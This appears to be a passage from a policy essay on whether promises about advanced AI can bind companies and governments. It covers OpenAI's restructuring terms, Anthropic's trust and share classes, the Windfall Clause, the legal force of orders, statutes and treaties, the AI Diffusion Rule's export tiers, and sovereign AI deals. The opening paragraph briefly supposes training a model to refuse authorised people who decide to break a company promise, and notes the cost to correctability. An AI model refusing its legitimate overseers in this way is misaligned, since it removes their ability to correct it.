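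Statements can also guide the training of AI models, as Microsoft intends its draft code of conduct to do. If a company trained its models to honour its promise to the public, it would have to retrain them or overcome their refusal to break that promise. This safeguard could remain after the original staff had left. But whoever holds the weights can retrain a model. Microsoft's draft also puts human control first, so a model that followed it would probably obey an authorised person who had decided to break a promise. Training a model to refuse such a person would protect the promise better, but would also make the model harder to correct if its training had gone wrong.

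A clear statement also creates expectations inside an organisation. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. Employees will find it easier to resist together if they agree that their employer has broken a promise. They are much more likely to agree on whether the company published a model's weights by a certain date than on whether power was "unduly" concentrated.

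Finally, a written promise may give courts and regulators something to enforce, but they must do so while they still can. Most of the other effects also depend on what happens before anyone has a decisive advantage. A statement can influence who gains the advantage, what kind of organisation they lead and what they have already given away by then, but it does much less to restrain someone who already has it.

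### When sincerity does not last

A sincere promise is still only as durable as the values behind it. Fearon assumed that motives never change, so any drift in a holder's values is a further problem. Suppose that each year there is a probability h that v falls below the 20 needed in the earlier example, whether because the leader's values drift or because someone else takes over. The chance that the promise survives T years is

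(1 − h)ᵀ

If h is 5 percent, the promise has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty. These numbers are also illustrative. A holder might keep a decisive advantage for much longer than fifty years.

A change of leadership is the most easily observed reason a promise may not hold. Biden may have been sincere when he issued his main executive order on AI, but Trump still revoked it. A founder who controls a company can prevent such a reversal for a time, but not forever. Values can also change while the same person stays in charge. Altman led OpenAI both when it pledged to stop competing with a safer project and when he left that pledge out of its new principles. He may have learned something in the meantime, but a leader whose values had drifted would probably give the same explanation and might believe it.

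Drift can also make a leader more generous, and elections sometimes replace a bad government with a better one. But a change toward selfishness is harder to reverse, because a selfish holder of a decisive advantage could use it to ensure that nobody more generous ever took over, while a generous holder might leave its successors free to become selfish. A leader who sincerely wanted a promise to last would therefore have reason to give up some power before gaining the advantage, as Kydland and Prescott thought a ruling majority might rationally choose a constitution that limits its power.

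## Which statements are legally binding

A promise about AI has legal force to the extent that an outsider can take the promisor to court and the promisor cannot cancel the promise alone. A constitution can limit a majority for similar reasons, because courts enforce it and the majority cannot easily repeal it. The table ranks the main kinds of statement on that basis, from most to least binding, so a statement can rank high even if it promises very little.

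| Statement | Who can enforce it | Remedy | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with California | The state's attorney general | A court order | Written consent of both sides |
| A contract to give away extreme profits (apparently none signed so far) | Whoever the contract names | Payment of the debt | Consent of the parties |
| Statute | Prosecutors, regulators and sometimes private parties | Fines, damages or court orders | Another statute |
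| Agency rule | The agency; courts, if the agency breaks its own rule | Fines, refused licences or court orders | A new rule |
| A public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests | Shareholders with enough stock | Usually a court order | A vote of the board and shareholders |
| Anthropic's trust | Its trustees | Replacing some directors | The founders and employees together |
| Treaty | Other member states | Protest or retaliation, rarely a court | Withdrawal |
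| Executive order | The president | Dismissing officials who disobey | The president's signature |
| Essay, statement of principles or strategy | Nobody | None | A new version |

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. For Anthropic, that benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

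The duty matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much for it in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that objection. An AI company close to a decisive advantage might receive similar offers, and if it were a public benefit corporation, its directors could consider what the buyer would do with that advantage.

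But the law does not specify how much weight each interest deserves. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts will uphold a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. At that value, shareholders can sue if they own one part in 750,000 of the company.

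A campaign group could therefore buy shares and sue on humanity's behalf, though it would probably lose unless the directors had behaved outrageously. People who own no shares cannot sue over how the directors balance profit against humanity's interests, even though they are the supposed beneficiaries. Most shareholders with a complaint will want more profit.

### OpenAI's terms with two states

OpenAI has made firmer commitments because it began as a charity. When it restructured in 2025, it first proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, pressed it to keep the nonprofit in charge. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation. It alone can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can remove them, which on paper gives it nearly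 all the control.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". The attorney general is elected by the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms in most detail. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance the two. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at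 least once a year.

The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission, a change of control, a material reduction in the Foundation's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. This would give the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the change. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, so the likely remedy is a court order to comply.

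The agreement also bears on whether OpenAI's 2018 Charter is still in force. OpenAI agreed that the new company would publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission" (PBC stands for public benefit corporation). Delaware lists using those principles among OpenAI's commitments. Six months later, Altman left the pledge to stop and assist a safer project out of the new principles. OpenAI could hardly have withdrawn the Charter then without breaking its commitments to California and Delaware, which may be why it stayed on the website. However, it is unclear whether the duty to publish the Charter includes a duty to follow it, and the California agreement does not require notice of changes to it. An attorney general who tried to enforce the pledge would have a plausible case but might lose.

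The Foundation's control also has weak points. It lasts only while the Foundation keeps a special class of shares, which its board can give up. Delaware requires only two directors who serve the nonprofit alone, so most can sit on both boards and might largely be overseeing themselves. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* feared that the business could end up making the decisions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) and called the outcome "a substantial improvement", but still found it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

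The states that enforce the terms have their own interests. California's first term requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters there, and the agreement cites the jobs and tax revenue the company brings as benefits. If OpenAI's structure hurt a sale of shares, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the terms. If they agreed, the protection would weaken without anyone breaking a promise.

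Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, sued as a private citizen to enforce its founding purpose, accusing Altman and Brockman of secretly turning to moneymaking. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the jury applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026), but no ruling had been reported by early December.

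Musk's case against OpenAI leaves open whether a donor can hold the company to its original purpose. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came without conditions, and the jury never had to decide whether they did. But time limits on lawsuits are a serious problem for enforcing promises about AGI. A donor who has reason to suspect a breach, but waits to see how the company behaves once it has AGI, may lose the right to sue.

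### The end of OpenAI's profit cap

The restructuring also ended OpenAI's most specific promise about who would receive its profits. When OpenAI began taking money from investors in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond investors' limits would go to the nonprofit. The cap was a plan for the enormous profits that a decisive advantage might bring, and would have had little effect on an ordinary success.

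The attorneys general let OpenAI abolish the cap, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* recounts. The Foundation's stake now grows in value with everyone else's. To see the difference, suppose that the old caps would have allowed investors $1 trillion in total, and that the company eventually pays out V trillion dollars, with V at least 1. Ignoring later changes in the stake, the nonprofit receives:

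under the cap: V − 1

with a 26 percent stake: 0.26V

If payouts total $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap and $260 billion with the stake. If they total $10 trillion, it gets $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion with the stake. The stake is better for the nonprofit until payouts reach about $1.35 trillion. Beyond that, the cap is better, by an amount that grows with payouts. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which narrows the gap somewhat.

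Removing the cap on investors' profits favoured investors most if profits became very large, which is the case the cap was written for. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the cap discouraged investors whose money it needed, and that a valuable stake today is worth more to a charity than a claim on profits that may never come. The cap was easier to remove than it looked, because it was an arrangement between OpenAI and its investors, and both wanted to end it. Only the two attorneys general could represent the public, which stood to lose from the change.

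### Anthropic's trust and its investors

Anthropic has no comparable agreement with a state. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five seats are for trustees with no financial stake in the company. A single special share lets the trust elect and remove what Anthropic calls a majority of the board. Ortutay explains that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust's majority therefore depends on the seventh director, whom it nominates, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent before that director can be appointed or removed. Gadinis points out that the trustees also cannot make the directors' everyday decisions.

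The seven founders jointly own another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder could give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and still have a say over that vote. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent, so they would still have that say after fulfilling the pledge.

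The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Anthropic has protected its mission well against outside investors but much less well against its founders, who would be the main people to restrain if the company gained a decisive advantage.

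The securities filing describes danger more openly than most company documents do. Anthropic tells investors that AI may come to have a "tremendous and potentially decisive influence" on human affairs, and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow frontier development unilaterally, and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

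Unlike an essay by Amodei, these statements have a legal effect, because people who buy shares can sue if a filing materially misleads them. They could recover their own losses this way, but could not force the company to serve humanity. The passages about the mission mainly give Anthropic permission to put humanity ahead of profit, since investors who knew it might do so can hardly complain if it does. The passages don't specify when it must do so.

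Anthropic has also put about 5 percent of its shares into its Public Benefit Fund. They are worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The shares carry no votes, so the fund offers the public some of the proceeds but no say in how Anthropic uses its AI.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford University, 2020) proposes a contract that, unlike a fixed stake, would oblige a company to donate a larger share of its profits as they became extreme. The donations would be for the benefit of humanity, and the company would sign the contract long before it had a serious prospect of such profits.

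The payment works like income tax, with a higher rate for each bracket of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues tie the brackets to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. An illustrative schedule of this kind would charge nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world product, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent above that. If world product is $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe, in billions of dollars:

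0.01 × (1,000 − 100) + 0.20 × (2,000 − 1,000) = 9 + 200 = 209

That is about a tenth of its profit. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. A full year at that rate would be $67 billion, so Anthropic would owe nothing even if all its revenue were profit. The clause's main attraction is that a company can sign it when doing so costs almost nothing. For the same reason, signing would not be a costly signal.

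One objection is that companies would avoid paying by moving profits to affiliates or paying them out as salaries. Careful drafting could prevent some of this. A harder case is a company that uses its best AI to gain power instead of selling it, because such a company might have a decisive advantage and hardly any profit. Investors may also prefer a rival that has not signed, although brackets that start so high should not worry many of them.

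Another objection is that directors have no right to promise away shareholders' money. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that American law generally lets companies give to charity, and gives public benefit corporations even more freedom. The most serious difficulty is enforcement, because someone must have the right to sue, such as a foundation that is a party to the contract, and a court must be able to collect from what may be the most powerful company in history. A government might also tax or seize the windfall before the company could distribute it.

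No AI company appears to have signed the clause. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's old cap on profits, which OpenAI removed as very large profits began to look possible.

### Orders, rules, statutes and treaties

The American texts that call for AI dominance nearly all come from the president or his officials. A president can revoke an executive order by signing another, as Trump did with Biden's. Executive orders direct officials, and usually end with a clause that denies anyone else the right to enforce them in court. A foreign government relying on Trump's order to promote AI exports therefore could not sue if he changed his mind. A strategy such as the Action Plan has even less force, because its recommendations take effect only after further decisions.

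Agency rules usually last longer. An agency normally has to publish a draft, consider comments and explain any change, and a court can strike down an arbitrary rule. But Congress has exempted export controls, the rules that matter most to foreign buyers of AI chips, from most of these requirements. That makes them among the easiest rules to reverse and helps explain how quickly the Trump administration could drop the AI Diffusion Rule.

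Statutes are the hardest to reverse, because repealing one requires another statute, which both houses of Congress must pass and the president must sign, unless Congress overrides a veto. The National AI Initiative Act became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill passed over Trump's veto, and it has remained in force through two changes of president. One of its purposes is to ensure continued American leadership in AI research, but it does not limit what the country may do with that lead.

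Chinese laws offer less protection against the country's own leaders, because the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts. In 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to two to abolish the limit on presidential terms. A Chinese statute restricting the use of a decisive advantage would last only as long as the leadership wanted.

The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can repeal a statute, although making a treaty is harder because two-thirds of the Senate must consent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences so that neither side could launch a nuclear attack without facing retaliation. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal without asking the Senate, and a court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress challenging the withdrawal. The United Nations Charter already forbids states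 to conquer one another, whether or not they use AI, but the United States and China can each veto enforcement by the Security Council.

The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is also a treaty, but it seems to require little of members beyond taking part. SESEC's summary lists no models, computing power or money that members must hand over. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty only has to avoid defeating its purpose, so the other founders had almost no obligations under the agreement when China became the first to ratify it in November 2026.

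Xi's promise of 5,000 training places is in a speech rather than in the agreement, but a speech can sometimes bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the announcements were clear and France had meant them to be binding. Xi's number is at least clear, unlike most of what governments have said about sharing AI. But neither China nor the United States accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so a country that never received its places would have no obvious court in which to bring a complaint.

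## What the AI Diffusion Rule showed about sharing with allies

Officials who promise to share AI rarely say how much they will share. The AI Diffusion Rule was specific because exporters need lists and numbers to comply with an export control. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, to set which countries could buy advanced AI chips, how many they could have, and who could hold the weights of the strongest closed models. Harithas (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought it might be "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". The Trump administration abandoned it four months later, before companies had to comply with most of it.

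### Three tiers of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and to a longer list of countries since 2023. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export them anywhere in the world. The exceptions depended mainly on where the buyer had its headquarters, and they sorted countries into three tiers.

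| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | In North America, the United States and Canada; in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland; in Asia and the Pacific, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand | No licence and no cap for local companies that certify they will follow certain conditions | Local companies may receive them if they meet security standards |
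| Middle | All other countries, including Poland, Israel and India | A national cap, with some ways around it | Normally refused, except at secure sites run by first-tier companies |
| Bottom | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Normally refused | Normally refused |

A first-tier country needed measures to keep advanced technology from reaching hostile states, and an environment in which firms would use AI to advance the interests it shared with the United States. An alliance with the United States was neither necessary nor sufficient. Ireland, which is neutral, was in the first tier, but 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27 were not.

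From 2025 to 2027, each middle-tier country could install chips with a combined rating of up to 790 million units of "total processing performance". The bureau would normally approve licences up to that cap and refuse them beyond it. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent. Small orders, up to 26.9 million units per buyer per year, needed no licence.

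Data-centre operators could avoid the caps by getting the bureau's approval in advance. A company from the first tier could apply for a universal approval, which would let it build in any country outside the bottom tier. It could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. An American company with this approval also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

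Companies from the middle tier could apply for a national approval. Each approval covered one country and came with a separate allowance that grew every quarter. It required an operator to stop depending on advanced chips from Chinese companies, report any joint ventures with them, and prevent the use of its equipment for censorship or unlawful surveillance, according to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The operator's government also needed an arrangement with Washington, and the approval could lapse if either government ended it.

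The control on weights covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size. The bureau also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. The effective threshold was therefore

T = max(10²⁶, C)

where C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best one that anyone can download. If Meta or a Chinese laboratory had published a strong enough model, T would have risen and American companies could have exported more of their own weights.

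### What a middle-tier cap was worth

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip when the rule came out, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of 15,824. A middle-tier country's cap was therefore

790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips

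This was the total for three years. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so all 49,900 would use about 70 megawatts. A large AI data centre of 2026 can have close to a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) for its computers. The country's whole cap would have used about 7 percent of that power. If the country had bought newer chips, the share would have been smaller, because they use up more of the cap per watt.

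The bureau's forecast was lower but supports a similar conclusion. The bureau set the allowance for nationally approved operators to trail, by about a year, the size of the chip cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. The allowance for 2027 was 5.064 billion units, or about 320,000 H100s, so the bureau must have expected a frontier cluster of roughly that size in 2026. That cluster alone would have been more than six times a middle-tier country's cap.

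The cap was also the same for every country, regardless of population. It would have allowed India one H100 for every 29,000 people and Luxembourg one for every 14. The cap makes more sense as a limit on how large a cluster anyone could build in one place than as a way to divide chips fairly among partners.

### Hosting chips and owning them

A middle-tier country could have hosted far more chips than its cap suggests if someone else owned them. Suppose an American company with universal approval had computing power equal to a million H100s. It could have installed the equivalent of 70,000 H100s in Poland, more than Poland's entire cap, and they would not have counted towards that cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. Poles could have used these chips, and Poland would have had the jobs and the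 electricity costs, but the company would have decided what to run on them.

The rule's treatment of models showed the same preference. The bureau placed no new restrictions on using even the most advanced models over the internet, so a Polish hospital could have kept paying for an American chatbot. But approved operators needed the bureau's permission to train a controlled model anywhere outside the first tier. Countries in the middle tier would have had broad access to AI and some freedom to develop it, up to a limit set by Washington.

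A Polish company with national approval could have had about 320,000 H100s by 2027, far more than one without it, and several such companies could have operated in the same country. The rule was still designed to keep such a company about a year behind. That delay is an inconvenience if progress is gradual. But if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion, the United States was planning to keep a potentially decisive lead over its own partners.

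The rule did not cap chip exports to close allies, but it required them to help enforce the caps on other countries. A French cloud provider that used the first-tier exception had to certify that it would not rent a Polish company enough computing power to train a controlled model. The bureau also claimed authority over models that foreigners trained on chips subject to American export controls. A French laboratory that built such a model would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Polish company, and the bureau would normally have refused it.

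First-tier countries also gained no decision rights. The bureau planned to review the allocations every year with the State, Energy and Defense departments, and gave foreign governments no role in that review. The rule also didn't require American companies to sell anything to allies or share any of the proceeds. It only let allies buy chips without an American obstacle, which was still valuable when many countries were competing for them.

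The rule somewhat resembles Amodei's entente, in which members share chips freely and deny them to adversaries. But Amodei would admit any country that met the coalition's standards, whereas Poland and India, both democracies, would have had to accept a cap or seek approval company by company. The limit on American companies would also have kept the largest share of their capacity at home, under the authority of American courts and officials.

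### Security reasons and objections

The bureau mainly argued that chips and weights could leak to China. Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. Weights are even harder to protect, because a thief who copies them once can send them anywhere, and nobody can recall them. Anyone who obtained the weights could also remove a model's safeguards more easily. The bureau feared that a hostile state or terrorist group might then use the model to develop biological weapons, conduct cyberattacks or monitor a population.

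The bureau also saw a danger in refusing to share. It believed the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trustworthy companies abroad had large quantities of chips, since some of them would find uses that American firms would miss. The rule was a compromise between these concerns. The bureau wanted a "staged" diffusion, in which it could study the risks of each generation of models and prepare defences before the weights and the largest clusters spread.

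This is a reasonable case for guarding the newest models, and the exceptions show that the bureau had considered the burden on others. But smuggling cannot fully explain the one-year delay, because the delay applied even to operators that had already met the security standards. The bureau imposed it partly to gain time to study the risks and probably also to keep the United States ahead, which it listed among the requirements of national security. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", which would make other countries dependent on whoever owned that infrastructure.

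Critics objected to the rule's scale and its effect on allies. Harithas described how "a simple line drawn around China" and a few other countries had become a system that dictated where chips could go, how owners must secure them and how they could share AI capabilities. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, called the rule a "chokepoint" strategy, with quotas that metered most countries' access to computing power.

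The strongest practical objection to rationing is that it may drive customers away. Poland, Israel and India could previously buy these chips without a licence, so the rule left them worse off. A government that learned it was not fully trusted, and that its allowance after 2027 was undecided, would have had reason to look for another supplier. No other supplier matched Nvidia in early 2025, which limited the immediate danger. But if a Chinese company had caught up, the rule would have helped it win these customers, and the United States would then have lost both the sales and its influence over how the buyers used AI.

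### From the rescission to the rule of November 2026

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to replace it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

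The replacement took a year and a half. In the meantime the rule remained in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts still mattered. The administration started its export programme but otherwise dealt with buyers case by case, as in the Gulf deals and the H200 sales to China. Middle-tier countries were no longer capped, but they had no published figure to plan around.

On 19 November 2026 the bureau formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The new rule is mostly about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance (only about 760 H100s) to companies based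 in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

The bureau also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it sees a risk that buyers there will divert them. American-headquartered companies operating in these countries are exempt, though exporters must report the sales. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Malaysia can get these chips only with Washington's permission, which an American competitor there may not need. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are founding members of WAICO, and this difference in treatment will help Beijing's argument that the United States obstructs other countries' AI.

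### One administration's intent or a government's

A rule is usually better evidence of intent than a speech, because officials have to decide who gets what and exporters can face penalties for ignoring it. The Diffusion Rule also drew on a year of work by the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies, so it reflected more than the views of a few political appointees. But the administration had a week left in office and would not have to deal with angry allies or lost sales. The rule shows in detail what Biden's officials thought was right, but it is poor evidence of how much allied anger and lost business they would have accepted to carry it out.

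Some of the intent did outlast them. Both administrations tried to keep advanced computing power from China, although Trump's made exceptions for sales. Both also made it easier for American companies than for local ones to build data centres in certain partner countries. The November rule keeps the worldwide reach of American controls over chips that foreigners make with American technology. The aim of technological leadership is older than either rule. Congress wrote it into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Trump signed in his first term and Biden's officials cited in the Diffusion Rule.

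The terms the United States set for friendly countries did not last. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips to Poland, Israel and India but left everyone abroad free to use American models over the internet. The Trump administration dropped the rationing, but in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. A foreign government could have predicted from the Diffusion Rule that Washington would keep trying to stay ahead, but not how Washington would treat other countries.

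Even within a single administration, agencies may have different intentions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally announce that somebody else wrote their rules, so the bureau may have wanted to distance itself from this one. If so, a country that had secured the Commerce Department's goodwill could still have been put on the list of five.

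## What AI companies offer to allied governments

Foreign governments can also make agreements directly with American AI companies. Since 2025, the companies have offered them data centres, customised chatbots, training for officials and cooperation on safety, often under the name "sovereign AI". Strictly speaking, the term means AI that a state can run and govern without another state's or company's permission, but sellers often use it for offers that give the state much less control.

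### OpenAI for Countries

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, an extension of Stargate, its project with Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centres in the United States. It offered to help other countries build data centres on their own territory, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and cultures, and raise start-up funds with local money and its own. In return, its partners would invest in Stargate and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI would coordinate the programme with the US government and aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

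A country that accepted OpenAI's offer would help pay for the American lead it depended on. It would gain access and perhaps some new industries, but OpenAI did not offer model weights or a share of its profits. The company's only statement on decision rights was that it was "excited to collaborate on future directions for global democratic input".

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus and builds on an agreement between the U.S. and Emirati governments. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)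 puts the cluster's cost at $30 billion and reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips and technology. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, the Emirati company that leads the project.

A data centre on a country's own soil can become a military target. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces warned that Stargate UAE might be next. The Straits Times reports that officials will probably spread most of the campus across the country and may put parts of it underground. The first 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. Builders have finished two buildings for them, and these buildings are now entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

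OpenAI's European projects have gone less well. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, OpenAI said it would "explore" using up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, to provide "sovereign capacity" for customers such as public services and national security agencies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the project in April until conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy were right. The pause did not break OpenAI's commitment, which was only to explore using the chips.

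Norway may still get the data centre planned as Stargate Norway, but private companies are deciding who uses it. OpenAI hoped to be an early customer of the 230-megawatt site, which was to have 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, according to its *Introducing Stargate Norway*. OpenAI did not reach an agreement with the developer, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft rented an additional 30,000 chips there instead. OpenAI will now lease the capacity through Microsoft, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

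OpenAI has also made deals that are mostly about using AI. In May 2026 Malta agreed to give its citizens free access to the paid version of ChatGPT. In November Abu Dhabi signed four agreements on subjects including permits and investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Later that month Chile signed a non-binding memorandum on training civil servants and advising start-ups. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum commits nobody to invest or buy anything, and that the US government's export programme supports it.

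### What the agreements contain

Two published memoranda show how little such agreements can require. One is the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, signed that July. The two sides support Britain's goal "to build sovereign AI in the UK", which they explain as ensuring that the country keeps driving critical research and "participates actively" in developing the technology, rather than controlling it. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and most of its practical ideas are things the two sides "may" do.

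The other is Anthropic's memorandum with Australia, which the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April 2026. Anthropic and Australia's AI Safety Institute are to exchange technical information, and the two sides will use the company's data to study AI's effects on the Australian economy. Anthropic also "intends to take steps" to give local industry and researchers access to its infrastructure. Again, the text has no legal effect. The exchange with the safety institute may be the most valuable part, because officials who learn early what new models can do will make better decisions about them, although it does not give them a veto. Anthropic (2026) separately announced AUD$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions.

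In April 2025 Microsoft went further and promised European governments that it would "promptly and vigorously contest" in court any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also promised to keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) reported that Microsoft had made the promise to go to court legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and had made a continuity agreement with Delos, a German cloud provider.

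Outside the United States, the French company Mistral has a framework agreement with France's armed forces ministry. The ministry will run Mistral's models on French infrastructure, and Mistral will adapt them using defence data, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the contract is for three years.

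| What the government gets | Britain from OpenAI | Australia from Anthropic | European governments from Microsoft | French armed forces from Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored at home | No promise | No promise | Storage within Europe | Yes, on French infrastructure |
| Local data centres | A possibility to explore | Forecasts of what Australia needs | Yes, run by Microsoft or national partners | France uses its own |
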